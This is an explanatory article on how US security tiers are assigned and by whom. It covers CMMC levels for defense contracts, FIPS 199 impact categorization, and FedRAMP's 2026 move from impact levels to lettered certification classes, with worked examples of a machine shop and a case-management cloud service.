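# How risk tiers are assigned in CMMC and FedRAMP, and who assigns them

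## What a security tier decides, and which officials are involved

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) and the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) are US government programs that sort suppliers into security tiers. CMMC applies to companies that work for the Department of Defense (DoD), and FedRAMP applies to cloud services that federal agencies use. In both programs, a higher tier generally means more security measures, more proof that they are in place, and higher costs.

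Suppose DoD wants a small machine shop to make brackets for a truck. If the shop will receive only delivery schedules and similar unpublished details, the contract is at CMMC Level 1. The shop must meet 15 basic security requirements and assess itself every year. If the shop also needs technical drawings that agencies must protect under a federal regulation, the contract moves to Level 2, which has 110 requirements. Under the program as DoD designed it, the shop then assesses itself every three years or, if the drawings count as defense-related, hires an accredited private assessor. Drawings that DoD considers critical would put the contract at Level 3. That level adds 24 requirements against advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for long periods), and a DoD team does the assessment.

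A company that does not hold the level a contract requires when DoD awards it cannot win the contract, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The review also gives DoD's estimates of what an assessment costs, which range from $4,042 to $117,768 depending on the type. A company may spend a good deal more, because DoD does not count money spent on meeting existing contract clauses as a cost of CMMC, according to the Department of War's (DoD's frequent name for itself since September 2025) *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). A company that has neglected those clauses has to meet them before its assessment.

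The level also determines whether a company can put off any requirements. The Department of War does not let Level 1 companies put off any of the 15 requirements. At Level 2, a company can hold a conditional status with some requirements unmet, but it must meet them within 180 days.

Under FedRAMP, an agency that wants to keep its case files in a commercial cloud service first rates its own system low, moderate or high, according to the harm that a loss of security would do. Each rating has its own list of controls, or specific security measures, with 156 for low, 323 for moderate and 410 for high, according to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. An independent private assessor examines the service at all three ratings, whereas in CMMC moving up the scale changes who does the assessment.

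Providers in higher tiers must produce more evidence, and produce it faster. Since July 2026 FedRAMP has given each service a class from A (the lowest) to D. Under FedRAMP's (2026) rules for its newer type of certification, a Class C provider needs at least two automated ways of checking each of the program's key security indicators, which are short statements of a security outcome. A Class D provider needs at least four. Deadlines for reporting security incidents depend on the class and the incident's severity. They range from one business day down to 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes.

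FedRAMP tells agencies that services in higher classes generally cost more. Its eligibility rules are looser than CMMC's. An agency with a moderate or even a high system may sometimes use a Class B service if it adds its own protections.

### Four decisions

Both purchases involve four decisions that people often treat as one: what the information is, which tier it needs, which controls that tier requires, and who verifies them.

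In the bracket contract, different bodies make each of these decisions. Laws, regulations and government-wide policies determine which kinds of information need protection, usually long before anyone drafts the contract. A DoD program office then picks the level but has no say over what it contains. The 15 requirements are in a clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. The 110 come from a publication of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and DoD chose the further 24 from a list of 35 in a companion publication. The company itself, a private assessor or DoD's own team verifies that the requirements are met.

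In the cloud purchase, the agency judges the harm and rates its system, while the provider chooses the class of its service. FedRAMP sets the controls for each class, drawing on a NIST catalog, and independent assessors check the provider's work.

Tier assignment places a contract, system or service in a risk class. It should be distinguished from verification because a flawless assessment against the wrong tier still leaves the information with the wrong protection. The distinction is harder to see in CMMC. The levels DoD labels "Level 2 (Self)" and "Level 2 (C3PAO)" carry the same 110 requirements and differ only in who checks them, so a program office that picks between them is choosing a verifier. Level 3 always requires a government assessor, so assigning that level also determines who does the checking.

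### The two programs

DoD set up CMMC in 2020 because it could not rely on contractors' word that they were following its existing rules for protecting sensitive information. A 2019 report by the department's Inspector General found that they did not follow those rules consistently, and Congress then required DoD to develop a common framework. Companies objected that the first version was too complex and too expensive, especially for small businesses, which make up roughly three-quarters of the defense supply base. DoD announced a simpler version in 2021, made it final in 2024 and began writing it into contracts on November 10, 2025. GAO reports that about 200,000 companies supply the department. The level each one needs depends on what information its contracts involve.

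CMMC covers two kinds of information. Federal contract information (FCI) is non-public information that the government provides, or a contractor generates for the government, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. In the example, the technical drawings would be CUI and the delivery schedules would be FCI.

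FedRAMP is older, dating from 2011, and serves the whole federal government. It gives agencies shared evidence about a cloud service, so that each does not have to investigate it from scratch. The program traditionally sorted services by impact level, a rating of low, moderate or high for the harm a loss of security would cause. For services, its 2026 rules replaced those labels with the four classes. Class A is an entry tier with no direct predecessor among the impact levels, for providers that have recently passed certain other security reviews. Once a federal customer uses a Class A service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher, according to FedRAMP (2026).

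Both programs stop short of classified information, which has separate rules.

| CMMC level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | FedRAMP impact level (nearest class since 2026) | Controls | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | FCI | 15 | The company, every year | Low (Class B) | 156 | Independent assessor |
| Level 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or a private assessor (C3PAO), every three years | Moderate (Class C) | 323 | Independent assessor |
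| Level 3 | Critical CUI | 110 plus 24 | A DoD team (DIBCAC), every three years | High (Class D) | 410 | Independent assessor |

Since July 13, 2026, DoD program offices may require only the self-assessed levels, Level 1 (Self) and Level 2 (Self). DoD agencies must also remove the other levels from existing solicitations, according to *DoD CMMC Phase II* by the law firm Pillsbury. The department made the change by memorandum without amending the regulations, according to NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, so the table still describes the rules as written. The restriction was still in place at the end of October, when Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* described reform proposals as options that DoD had not approved.

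The table lists CMMC and FedRAMP tiers in the same rows for convenience, but no rule makes Level 1 equivalent to Low. The counts are not comparable either, because CMMC's requirements and FedRAMP's controls come from different NIST documents that divide the work differently. The control counts come from FedRAMP's 2023 lists; the 2026 list for each class has one fewer control.

### The officials and the assessors

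On the defense side, tier assignment starts with the program office, the government team that needs the product or service and defines the contract's requirements. In the regulations, this team is the "program manager or requiring activity". Its staff choose the CMMC level based on the information the contractor will handle, which they know or should know.

The contracting officer is the official with legal authority to sign and change contracts and to issue solicitations, the public documents that invite companies to bid. After the program office chooses a level, the contracting officer states it in the solicitation, which makes the internal choice binding on every bidder.

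The CMMC Program Management Office, under DoD's Chief Information Officer, writes policy for the program and oversees it. Despite the similar name, it is separate from the program offices that buy goods and services, and it does not choose the CMMC levels for their contracts.

CMMC third-party assessment organizations (C3PAOs) are private bodies that carry out Level 2 certification assessments and issue the certificates. The Cyber AB, a nonprofit, authorizes and accredits them under a no-cost contract with DoD. According to GAO, there were 92 authorized C3PAOs in December 2025. Each must first pass a Level 2 assessment of its own systems, since it will see the weak points of the companies it assesses.

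The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) carries out those assessments of the assessors. It is a team within the Defense Contract Management Agency, the part of DoD that oversees contractors' performance. DIBCAC also conducts every Level 3 assessment and issues the resulting certificates. Both DIBCAC and C3PAOs assess a company against a level that someone else has already chosen for the contract.

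The main official on the cloud side is the authorizing official, a senior person in an agency who accepts the risk of running a system or using a cloud service. FedRAMP's staff review a provider's evidence and grant certification, and independent assessors (called 3PAOs until the 2026 rules renamed them) test the provider's claims, but neither group can accept risk on an agency's behalf.

### A level for a contract, a class for a service

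CMMC and FedRAMP assign tiers to different things. A CMMC level applies to a contract, and the Department of War limits the program to contractors' unclassified systems that process, store or transmit FCI or CUI. The machine shop could therefore hold a Level 1 contract and a Level 2 contract at the same time. It could also keep the drawings on a separate network so that the 110 requirements did not apply to every computer in the building.

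Subcontractors must also meet a level, a requirement that contracting officials call flow-down. The level depends on the information the subcontractor itself will handle, so a firm that only anodizes the brackets and never sees CUI does not need Level 2 just because the machine shop does. If the main contract is at Level 3, a subcontractor that receives CUI needs at least Level 2 with a private assessment, unless the government gives more specific instructions.

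A FedRAMP class, by contrast, belongs to a cloud service that any number of agencies may use, and the provider picks the class. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* recommends that a provider with no federal customers start at Class A. If customers already require certification, it recommends the lowest class that satisfies them. A provider that already holds a certification should move up according to what agencies need and will pay for. A provider must apply for a new certification to change class in either direction.

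A provider often chooses its class before it knows which agencies will buy the service or what they will store in it, so the class cannot determine how sensitive an agency's data is. Agencies remain responsible for that rating, and FedRAMP tells them to rate their own systems before judging whether a service has sufficient protections. It also warns them not to treat classes as one-for-one replacements for low, moderate and high, because a class measures how much evidence the provider has committed to supplying, not how secure the service is. A company with excellent security may stop at Class B because it does not want to pay for more reporting.

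Davis Wright Tremaine interprets the change more simply, treating the classes as levels of security, with Class B as the former Low, Class C as the former Moderate and Class D as the former High. This is close to accurate for services with the older Rev5 certification, because the control lists are nearly identical to those of the old impact levels. It will fit less well as providers move to the newer 20x certification, where the classes differ largely in how much automated proof a provider must give. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027.

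A program office that sets a CMMC level too low exposes the information in that contract and its subcontracts, and no later step in the assessment will correct the mistake. A provider that picks a low FedRAMP class does not expose any data by doing so, because an authorizing official still has to decide what data to put in the service. That safeguard works only if the official makes a fresh judgment. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that "far too many people" inside and outside government had taken a FedRAMP authorization to mean that the risk was acceptable everywhere, and gives this as a reason for replacing the word "authorization" with "certification".

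## 2002 to 2010: rating systems by the harm a breach would cause

The low, moderate and high ratings that agencies give their own systems predate FedRAMP and go back to the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA), which became law in December 2002. FISMA requires each agency to run a security program for the information and systems that support its work, including those that a contractor or another agency runs for it. Agencies are supposed to match protection to risk, which would be hard to do consistently without a common way of rating their systems.

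Congress therefore told NIST to write standards for sorting all federal information and systems into categories, recommend which types of information belong in each, and set minimum security requirements for each category. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), or FIPS 199 (Federal Information Processing Standard 199), created the categories. NIST expected a common scale to help officials coordinate security across agencies and to make agencies' reports to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget more consistent. A guide to information types, SP 800-60, followed in June 2004. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, added the requirements.

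Agencies must follow both standards, and FISMA does not allow waivers of them. Neither standard covers classified information or national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command.

### Three objectives and three grades of harm

FISMA names three security objectives. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to see it. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction. Availability means people can reach and use the information or system when they need it.

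For each objective, officials ask how much harm a loss would do to the organization's operations, its assets or individuals. The potential impact is low if they could expect a "limited" adverse effect, moderate if they could expect a "serious" one, and high if they could expect a "severe or catastrophic" one. NIST explains each phrase with four kinds of harm, joined by "or", so any one of them is enough.

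| Impact | Adverse effect | Organization's primary functions | Damage to assets | Financial loss | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Continue, but noticeably less effective | Minor | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Continue, but significantly less effective | Significant | Significant | Significant, but no loss of life or serious life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | One or more cannot continue | Major | Major | Severe or catastrophic, with loss of life or serious life-threatening injuries |

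Each type of information gets three ratings, which officials write as a security category (SC):

SC information type = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

In one of NIST's examples, public information on an organization's web server is rated "not applicable" for confidentiality and moderate for both integrity and availability. A leak of public information harms nobody, but an intruder could do serious harm by altering it or taking the site down. CMMC levels, by contrast, depend only on non-public information.

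Officials may use "not applicable" only for the confidentiality of an information type. They must rate a whole system at least low on all three objectives, because even a system that holds only public information has passwords and settings to protect.

### From information types to a baseline

Before rating a system, an agency has to decide where one system ends and the next begins. NIST's 2008 revision of SP 800-60 leaves this decision to each agency's policy. The agency's chief information officer, its senior security officer and the mission owners (the officials whose work the system supports) take part. The rating then takes four steps.

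Mission owners and information owners begin by listing every type of information the system takes in, stores, processes or puts out. An agency that promotes economic development, for example, might list intellectual property protection and financial sector oversight.

The system's security officer then gives each type a provisional rating for each objective. *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories* (Stine, Kissel and colleagues, 2008) provides a catalog of information types with suggested ratings. The officer can also apply the FIPS 199 tests directly.

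Next, the security officers and the owners adjust the provisional ratings, because the same kind of information can do very different amounts of harm depending on the context. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a new edition, compares three lists of names, addresses and phone numbers: one of newsletter subscribers, one of people who have filed for retirement benefits, and one of undercover law enforcement officers. A single catalog rating for "names and addresses" could not be right for all three. Timing, legal requirements and data sharing can also justify a change, and officials must record their reasons for any adjustment.

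Finally, for each objective, officials assign the system the highest rating among all its information types. They also consider the information as a whole and may adjust the result, for example because many records that are harmless on their own become sensitive when combined.

In FIPS 200, NIST reduces the system's three ratings to one by again taking the highest, a rule called the high-water mark. A system is low-impact only if all three ratings are low, and a single high rating makes it high-impact. The system's level is therefore the highest rating that any of its information types has for any objective, apart from any adjustments that officials make.

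NIST's reason for the rule is that the three objectives depend on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others. For instance, an intruder who steals an administrator's password has breached confidentiality, but can then alter records or shut the system down.

The impact level determines the baseline, the set of controls the agency starts from. NIST keeps a large catalog of controls, SP 800-53, and publishes three security baselines to go with it, one for each impact level.

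### A power plant and a purchasing system

FIPS 199 illustrates the method with a power plant's control system, which manages the distribution of electricity to a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data and routine administrative information. The plant's managers expect no harm from a leak of the sensor data, but severe or catastrophic harm if someone falsifies it or cuts it off. They rate the administrative information low for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

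| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Not applicable | High | High |
| Administrative information | Low | Low | Low |
| System, by the high-water mark | Low | High | High |
| System, after management's change | Moderate | High | High |

The managers then raise the system's confidentiality rating from low to moderate. They consider this more realistic, because an outsider could learn how the control system itself works and not just what data it holds. The final category is:

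SC SCADA system = {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, HIGH)}

(SCADA stands for supervisory control and data acquisition, the usual name for this kind of system.)

The managers had to intervene because the formula covers only information. NIST acknowledges in a footnote that a system's running programs also need protection, but assumes for simplicity that the ratings of the information types already reflect the worst case. At the power plant, that assumption makes the confidentiality rating too low.

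Under FIPS 200, which came two years later, the managers' change would not affect the baseline, because the system's integrity and availability ratings already make it high-impact. The change could still matter when the agency adapts the baseline to the system, since the plant now has a written judgment that a leak would do serious harm.

One of NIST's examples shows how a single information type can raise a whole system's tier. A contracting organization runs a system for large purchases. It holds sensitive contract information, which managers rate moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and administrative information, which they rate low in all three areas. The system takes the higher rating in each area, so its category is {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, LOW)}, which makes it moderate-impact.

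Suppose the organization replaces the administrative information with files from a fraud investigation into one of the bidders. It rates the files as NIST elsewhere rates extremely sensitive investigative information, with high confidentiality and moderate integrity and availability. The system's category becomes {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, MODERATE), (availability, MODERATE)}, which makes the whole system high-impact. The contract information is no more sensitive than before, but its system now needs the high baseline. On FedRAMP's 2023 lists, moving from moderate to high would add 87 controls for a cloud service.

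### Who proposes the category and who approves it

NIST divides up these decisions in its Risk Management Framework. The process starts with categorizing the system, followed by selecting, installing and testing controls, and then authorizing and monitoring the system. NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010) was the main guide to this process until NIST issued a new version in December 2018.

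In the current version, the system owner, who is responsible for developing and running the system, works out the category with the information owner. The authorizing official, or someone that official designates, reviews and approves it. If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official must approve the category first. The authorizing official considers whether the category suits the agency's mission and is consistent with those of its other systems. If the authorizing official rejects the category, the system owner must repeat the process and submit a new one.

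A security control also requires an agency to document the category and the reasoning behind it in the system's security plan, and to verify that the authorizing official has reviewed and approved the decision. Aerospace Corporation's *RA 2* reproduces the control's text.

NIST says agencies should revisit a category at least every three years, and whenever the system or the work it supports changes significantly. Events outside the system, such as a new mission or increased activity by attackers, may also be reason to review it.

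The authorizing official will later be accountable for the system's risk, and so has good reason to reject a category that is too low. But the official and the system owner usually answer to the same agency, which must also pay for the controls, and the framework does not require anyone outside the agency to approve the category.

### Criticisms and the usual replies

The grades depend heavily on adjectives. NIST sets no dollar thresholds separating minor, significant and major financial losses. It tells agencies to apply the definitions in light of their own organization and the national interest, so a loss of $5 million might be major for a small agency and minor for a large department. Two careful officials could also disagree about whether an outage would make their agency "noticeably" or "significantly" less effective. The line between moderate and high is somewhat clearer, because it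 depends partly on whether people could die and whether a primary function would stop.

The catalog of provisional ratings gives officials in different agencies the same starting point. NIST recommends that each agency set up a formal process for checking its categories against its priorities. It warns that ratings that are too high waste security resources, ratings that are too low leave important operations exposed, and these mistakes add up across an agency.

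FIPS 199 categories also leave out the likelihood of an attack, and NIST says explicitly that they reflect only the size of the expected harm. Two systems whose failure would do equal harm get the same category, even if one faces the public internet and the other sits on an isolated network. Leaving out probability lets officials rate a system without predicting what attackers will do. But the baseline doesn't reflect the two systems' different exposure, so the agency has to account for it afterward. NIST treats the category as only one input to a risk assessment, which also considers threats and weaknesses, and the agency can add controls to the baseline to deal with specific threats.

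Another problem with the high-water mark is cost. In the purchasing example, one set of investigative files brings everything else on the system under the high baseline. The rule also combines objectives that may have little to do with each other. A public weather feed rated high-impact only because people need it to stay online still starts from the full high baseline, including controls meant mainly to protect secrets. NIST's argument that the objectives depend on one another is convincing for stolen passwords, but less so for a feed with almost no secret information. The rules for national security systems keep the three ratings separate instead of using the high-water mark.

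Agencies can tailor the baseline by adjusting its controls to fit the system. The weather service, for example, might be able to justify dropping some of the secrecy controls. But NIST requires an agency to use every control in the baseline unless the tailoring guidance allows an exception. The agency must also get approval from appropriate officials and document the resulting set of controls in the security plan. Tailoring can save money on controls, but justifying each change takes work.

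Another reply is to split the system. OSA's *RA-02 Security Categorization*, a third-party copy of NIST's guidance on this control, advises organizations to consider moving higher-impact systems into separate physical domains and restricting network access to them. If the purchasing office moved its investigative files to a separate system, the original system would go back to moderate. The office would then have to document, assess and authorize two systems, and the savings would depend on how much of that work they could share. Splitting also gives the people who draw a system's boundary some control over its tier. They could lower the rating without reducing the possible harm if the split doesn't actually keep intruders in one part from reaching the other.

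### Revisions up to 2026

FIPS 199 has not changed since it was published in February 2004. As of March 2026, NIST's document history listed no other version.

The current edition of SP 800-60 dates from August 2008. NIST began to revise it in January 2024 with the working draft that contains the example of the three lists. NIST took comments until March 18, 2024, but does not appear to have issued a final version. The agency plans to give more weight to privacy, move the catalog into an online dataset, and align the information types with the CUI Registry, the National Archives' list of CUI categories. The draft has a proposed list of information types but no provisional ratings.

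In the draft, NIST also quotes CUI program guidance that agencies should protect the confidentiality of CUI at the moderate level or higher. An agency that stored technical drawings like the machine shop's on its own network should therefore rate the network at least moderate, even if its officials expected a leak to do little harm.

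## 2011 to 2026: how cloud services get a FedRAMP impact level

Many agencies may use the same cloud service for different kinds of data, so FedRAMP splits the tier assignment in two. The provider chooses a tier for its service, and each agency rates its own system and decides whether the service is good enough for that system.

FedRAMP introduced the lettered classes with its Consolidated Rules for 2026, launched on June 24, 2026. Providers could adopt the rules from July 4, 2026, and must generally follow them from January 1, 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026*.

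### How a provider picks a tier

Under the older labels, a provider first estimated what information its government customers were likely to store. It then rated that information using the FIPS 199 method and prepared for an assessment against the matching baseline. FedRAMP's *Understanding Baselines and Impact Levels* (2017) advised providers to understand their impact level when planning how to get authorized. The rating was partly a business decision, because a provider had to aim for the tier that its intended customers needed.

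Most providers rate their services because FedRAMP requires it, not because FIPS 199 binds them directly. FIPS 199 applies to federal information systems, and FedRAMP says that a commercial cloud service is usually only a component of one. The exceptions are services that the government builds and services that a provider runs on the government's behalf under an explicit contract.

A provider now names a target "certification profile", made up of a type, a class and a path. The type is either Rev5, which relies on written descriptions of NIST controls, or the newer 20x. The path depends on whether an agency or FedRAMP reviews the service first.

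Under FedRAMP's current rules, a Rev5 certification requires 155 controls for Class B, 322 for Class C and 409 for Class D. Class C adds controls such as separation of duties, backup sites for storage and processing, and exercises in which testers imitate real attackers. Class D's additions include screening of the provider's developers and real-time alerts when security logging fails. All three classes include NIST's control on security categorization, so a Rev5 provider still has to document a rating for its system.

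In a 20x certification, a Class C provider must show at least six months of results for its key security indicators, and a Class D provider at least 18 months. A new service can start without that history if it can collect these results. For Class B, FedRAMP recommends past results but does not require them.

Class A requires much less: the provider must address seven of the indicators and some basic rules on communication and incident reporting. FedRAMP also requires the provider to have passed another security review in the past 12 months. This can be an earlier FedRAMP review, one from GovRAMP (a similar program for state and local governments), or a SOC 2 Type II report, in which a private auditor examines how a company's controls worked over a period of time. A further assessment by a FedRAMP-recognized assessor is optional.

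### How an agency decides whether the service is enough

After an agency rates its own system and reads the provider's evidence, it can issue a written authorization to use the service. It records which settings it will control, which parts it will operate and which protections it will add. FedRAMP publishes the uses it presumes each class is adequate for, to give officials a starting point.

| Class | Presumed adequate for |
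|---|---|
| A | Pilots, setup and testing, or very low-risk uses such as public information |
| B | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate or high ones with compensating controls |
| C | Most low- or moderate-impact systems, and some high ones with compensating controls |
| D | Most systems at any impact level |

Compensating controls are protections that make up for ones the service lacks. For instance, an agency might encrypt files before uploading them so that a weakness in the provider's storage would expose only scrambled data.

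A service in a higher tier than the agency needs causes no security problem, though the agency may pay for assurance it has little use for. If the service's tier is lower than the agency's rating would suggest, FedRAMP does not forbid the purchase. The agency's authorizing official can add compensating controls, keep the most sensitive data out of the service, ask the provider for more evidence or choose another service.

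In a March 2026 notice, FedRAMP (2026) suggests that a provider that wants Class D but cannot find an agency sponsor could apply for Class C and describe its extra controls in an addendum. An agency with a high-impact system can then read the addendum and judge whether those controls cover what the system needs beyond Class C.

FedRAMP says this flexibility is consistent with the high-water mark because a system can contain components with different ratings, as long as the agency controls what information flows between them. For example, a high-impact system could use a Class B service to publish opening hours. The agency has to enforce that limit, since the service's class does not prevent an employee from uploading the wrong file.

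FedRAMP said in a January 2026 proposal that agencies regularly use cloud services in systems rated above or below the services' own tiers. The proposal strongly encourages this practice. It gives no figures and does not say how often agencies add protections when they put higher-rated data in a lower-tier service.

### A case-management service with two customers

Suppose a company sells online case-management software and expects government customers to keep health records in it. It judges that a leak of medical histories would do people serious harm, and that someone whose record was altered could lose a benefit until an official corrected it. It expects an outage to cause only delay. It rates the service moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. Under the high-water mark, the service is moderate overall, so the company seeks Class C.

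The first customer is an agency that handles injury claims from federal workers. Its staff read medical reports to decide who qualifies for payments, and they can reopen a claim if they make a mistake. The agency reaches the same ratings as the company.

The second customer is an agency that runs clinics. Its nurses want to check patients' allergies and current medicines in the same software before giving them a drug. A false entry, or an outage during an emergency, could kill someone, so the agency rates both integrity and availability high.

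| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's rating of the service | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate, so it seeks Class C |
| Claims agency's rating of its system | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| Clinic agency's rating of its system | Moderate | High | High | High |

Class C falls within FedRAMP's presumption for the claims agency. The agency's authorizing official must still read the evidence and decide how the agency will handle its own responsibilities, such as controlling which employees can open which files. If nothing in the evidence causes concern, the official can approve the service.

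The clinic agency's official has more to do. The official could use the software only for appointments and referrals, and keep allergies and medicines in a system built for high-impact data. The official could also keep the records in the software, with a local copy for outages, and require nurses to confirm allergies against a second source. If neither is practical in a busy clinic, the official could look for a Class D service or ask the company to bring its software up to Class D.

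The claims agency's approval does not decide anything for the clinics, and the company does not have to move up a tier because of the clinic agency's high rating. Guides that assign a tier to a type of data can obscure this. Continuum GRC's *Navigating FedRAMP’s Move to Certification Classes*, a compliance vendor's article, lists health records under High. That is right for the clinics, but it would put the claims agency one tier higher than its own estimate of the harm supports.

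### Who gained a say between 2011 and 2024

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies manage their information systems, created FedRAMP by memorandum in December 2011. The program began with baselines for low- and moderate-impact services. A Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of DoD, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, set the requirements. The board could also give a service a provisional authorization, which agencies could rely on in their own authorization decisions.

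Agencies could no longer start from their own control list for each cloud service, but they kept the power to rate their data and to accept or refuse the risk. Providers could now choose a tier that the whole government would recognize.

FedRAMP added a High baseline in 2016. Before then, it had no common tier for high-impact systems, so an agency with such a system had to decide for itself what to require of a cloud provider. With the new baseline, the board could help set the requirements for the most sensitive unclassified data, and providers could compete for that business.

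In 2017 FedRAMP added a lighter tier, Li-SaaS, for simple, low-impact online tools that hold no personal information beyond what people need to log in. Independent assessors tested fewer of the controls, and providers could vouch for some of the others. The agency had to decide whether its planned use was simple enough to qualify, so its judgment about its data could reduce the provider's work. Neither customer in the case-management example could have used this tier.

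Congress put the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022. The Act defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a service has completed FedRAMP's process, and the resulting package as information an agency can use to make its own decision. Agencies must presume that the assessment in the package is adequate. This makes it harder for an agency to demand a new assessment of the same controls, but the agency is still responsible for the risk. A new FedRAMP Board replaced the Joint Authorization Board, which stopped authorizing individual services.

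In July 2024, OMB replaced its 2011 memo with M-24-15, which encourages agencies to use a service at a different impact level from its FedRAMP tier where appropriate. Authorizing officials had always been able to do this, but they now had OMB's support if someone questioned the decision. OMB also told FedRAMP to use outside security reviews and to provide temporary certifications for pilots, which became the basis for Class A.

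FedRAMP gained the most from the 2024 memo, because it could now approve a service without waiting for an agency or a board. It has since said that the Act and the memo created a very different program with the same name. FedRAMP revised its guide for agencies in December 2024, according to the version history in its *Agency Authorization Playbook* (2025).

### From impact levels to lettered classes

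On January 13, 2026, FedRAMP proposed to stop labeling services as low, moderate or high. The same document addressed confusion over the word "authorization". Some agency security officials had adopted authorized services without reading the evidence, believing that someone else was overseeing them.

The impact levels caused a similar problem, because a "Moderate" label looked like a decision that the service was safe for moderate-impact data. The proposal would have replaced the labels with six numbered levels. Levels 4 and 6 were for providers that had adopted nearly all of FedRAMP's recommendations and gone a year without corrective action.

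Many commenters thought the extra levels meant that the underlying requirements would change. The numbers could also be confused with DoD's own numbered impact levels for cloud services. On February 25, 2026, FedRAMP announced that it would use letters and keep four baselines. For Rev5 services, Low and Li-SaaS would become Class B, Moderate Class C, and High Class D. FedRAMP's *Changelog* (2026) confirmed in May that the classes would replace the labels based on FIPS 199, and the June rules put the change into effect.

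FIPS 199 still influences the classes. FedRAMP says that they "loosely align" with the NIST baselines for the three impact levels. It calls the alignment loose because providers may tailor controls and agencies may combine components with different ratings. FedRAMP also describes the planned 20x version of Class D as suitable for work in which a security failure could cause catastrophic harm, including loss of life, which is close to the FIPS 199 definition of high impact.

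Changing the labels may not change how officials behave. FedRAMP's table of presumptions still pairs each class with impact levels, so an official in a hurry could read "Class C" as "Moderate". In July 2026 FedRAMP published a list of services marked "Class C (Moderate)" in a column headed "Impact Level". FedRAMP had planned to link the old and new labels during a transition period, so this usage may be temporary. Another FedRAMP page describes the numbered levels as if they had been adopted. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the machine-readable version of the rules takes precedence when such pages conflict with the rules.

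The letters remove the false suggestion that FedRAMP has judged an agency's data. But the new rules still rely on the authorizing official to read the evidence, a duty some officials were already ignoring under the old rules.

### Certification without an agency sponsor

Under the traditional process, a provider needed an agency sponsor. The sponsor reviewed the whole security package and authorized its own use of the service before FedRAMP would list it for others. This gave agencies indirect influence over tiers, because a provider that wanted High generally had to find an agency willing to do a High review.

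FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* shows how far that has changed.

| Class | 20x | Rev5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | No sponsor needed; applications opened August 3, 2026 | Not available |
| B | No sponsor needed; applications opened August 31, 2026 | Sponsor generally required |
| C | No sponsor needed; applications opened August 31, 2026 | Sponsor generally required |
| D | Planned for 2027 | Sponsor required |

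The case-management company could therefore get a 20x Class C certification before signing up any agency. It would choose the class, pay an independent assessor and apply to FedRAMP directly. An agency would have no say until it considered buying the service.

FedRAMP explains the old sponsor requirement mainly by its own lack of resources. A full Rev5 review is slow and expensive, and FedRAMP says it has never had the money or staff to do one for every service. Sponsors spread the work across the government. FedRAMP designed 20x with a smaller initial review, which its own staff could handle for all agencies. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot.

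A few Rev5 providers can also apply at Classes B and C without a sponsor. Cuts to agency staff and budgets had left some of them without one after they had invested heavily in the process. Since August 10, 2026, a provider has been able to apply this way if it lost a sponsor, or completed certain assessments, between January 2025 and March 2026. This option closes on June 11, 2027, when FedRAMP stops taking applications for new Rev5 certifications. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Time for a Change*, expects existing Rev5 certifications to end no later than 2028.

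Class D is the exception. FedRAMP's *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D* proposes a pilot of at most ten services, each of which must have a 20x Class C certification before December 1, 2026. Services would apply from December 1 to 4, and final submissions would be due on March 17, 2027. After the pilot, a service would have to hold Class C for six months without corrective action before moving up to Class D. It would also have to answer questions about foreign ownership and influence and, if it used another company's cloud, run on Class D infrastructure.

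These proposals would stop providers from choosing the top tier at the outset, which Rev5 allows. If 20x Class D is not ready by June 11, 2027, providers new to the program will be unable to apply for Class D until it is.

### What providers gain from a higher or lower tier

Providers have a financial reason to seek a low impact level. FedRAMP says Rev5 typically requires a company to build a separate government version of its product, with its own infrastructure and compliance staff. A company that sells mostly to private customers may never recover that cost. FedRAMP advises providers not to begin with Class C or D unless they have a contract with an agency that requires it. Coalfire, which assesses cloud services, gives similar advice in *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open*.

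A higher tier lets a provider serve more agency systems without special arrangements. The case-management company could sell to the claims agency with a Class B certification, but the agency would have to add its own protections and justify them. It could approve a competitor with Class C more easily. Defense contractors also create demand for the middle tier, because a DoD contract clause requires those that store CUI with an outside cloud provider to use one that meets FedRAMP Moderate or its equivalent.

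A provider that lowers its class also takes a commercial risk. FedRAMP warns of severe consequences for the provider and its customers, and recommends giving at least 120 days' notice. An agency that relied on Class C evidence would have to decide whether less evidence was still enough, perhaps after moving years of records into the service.

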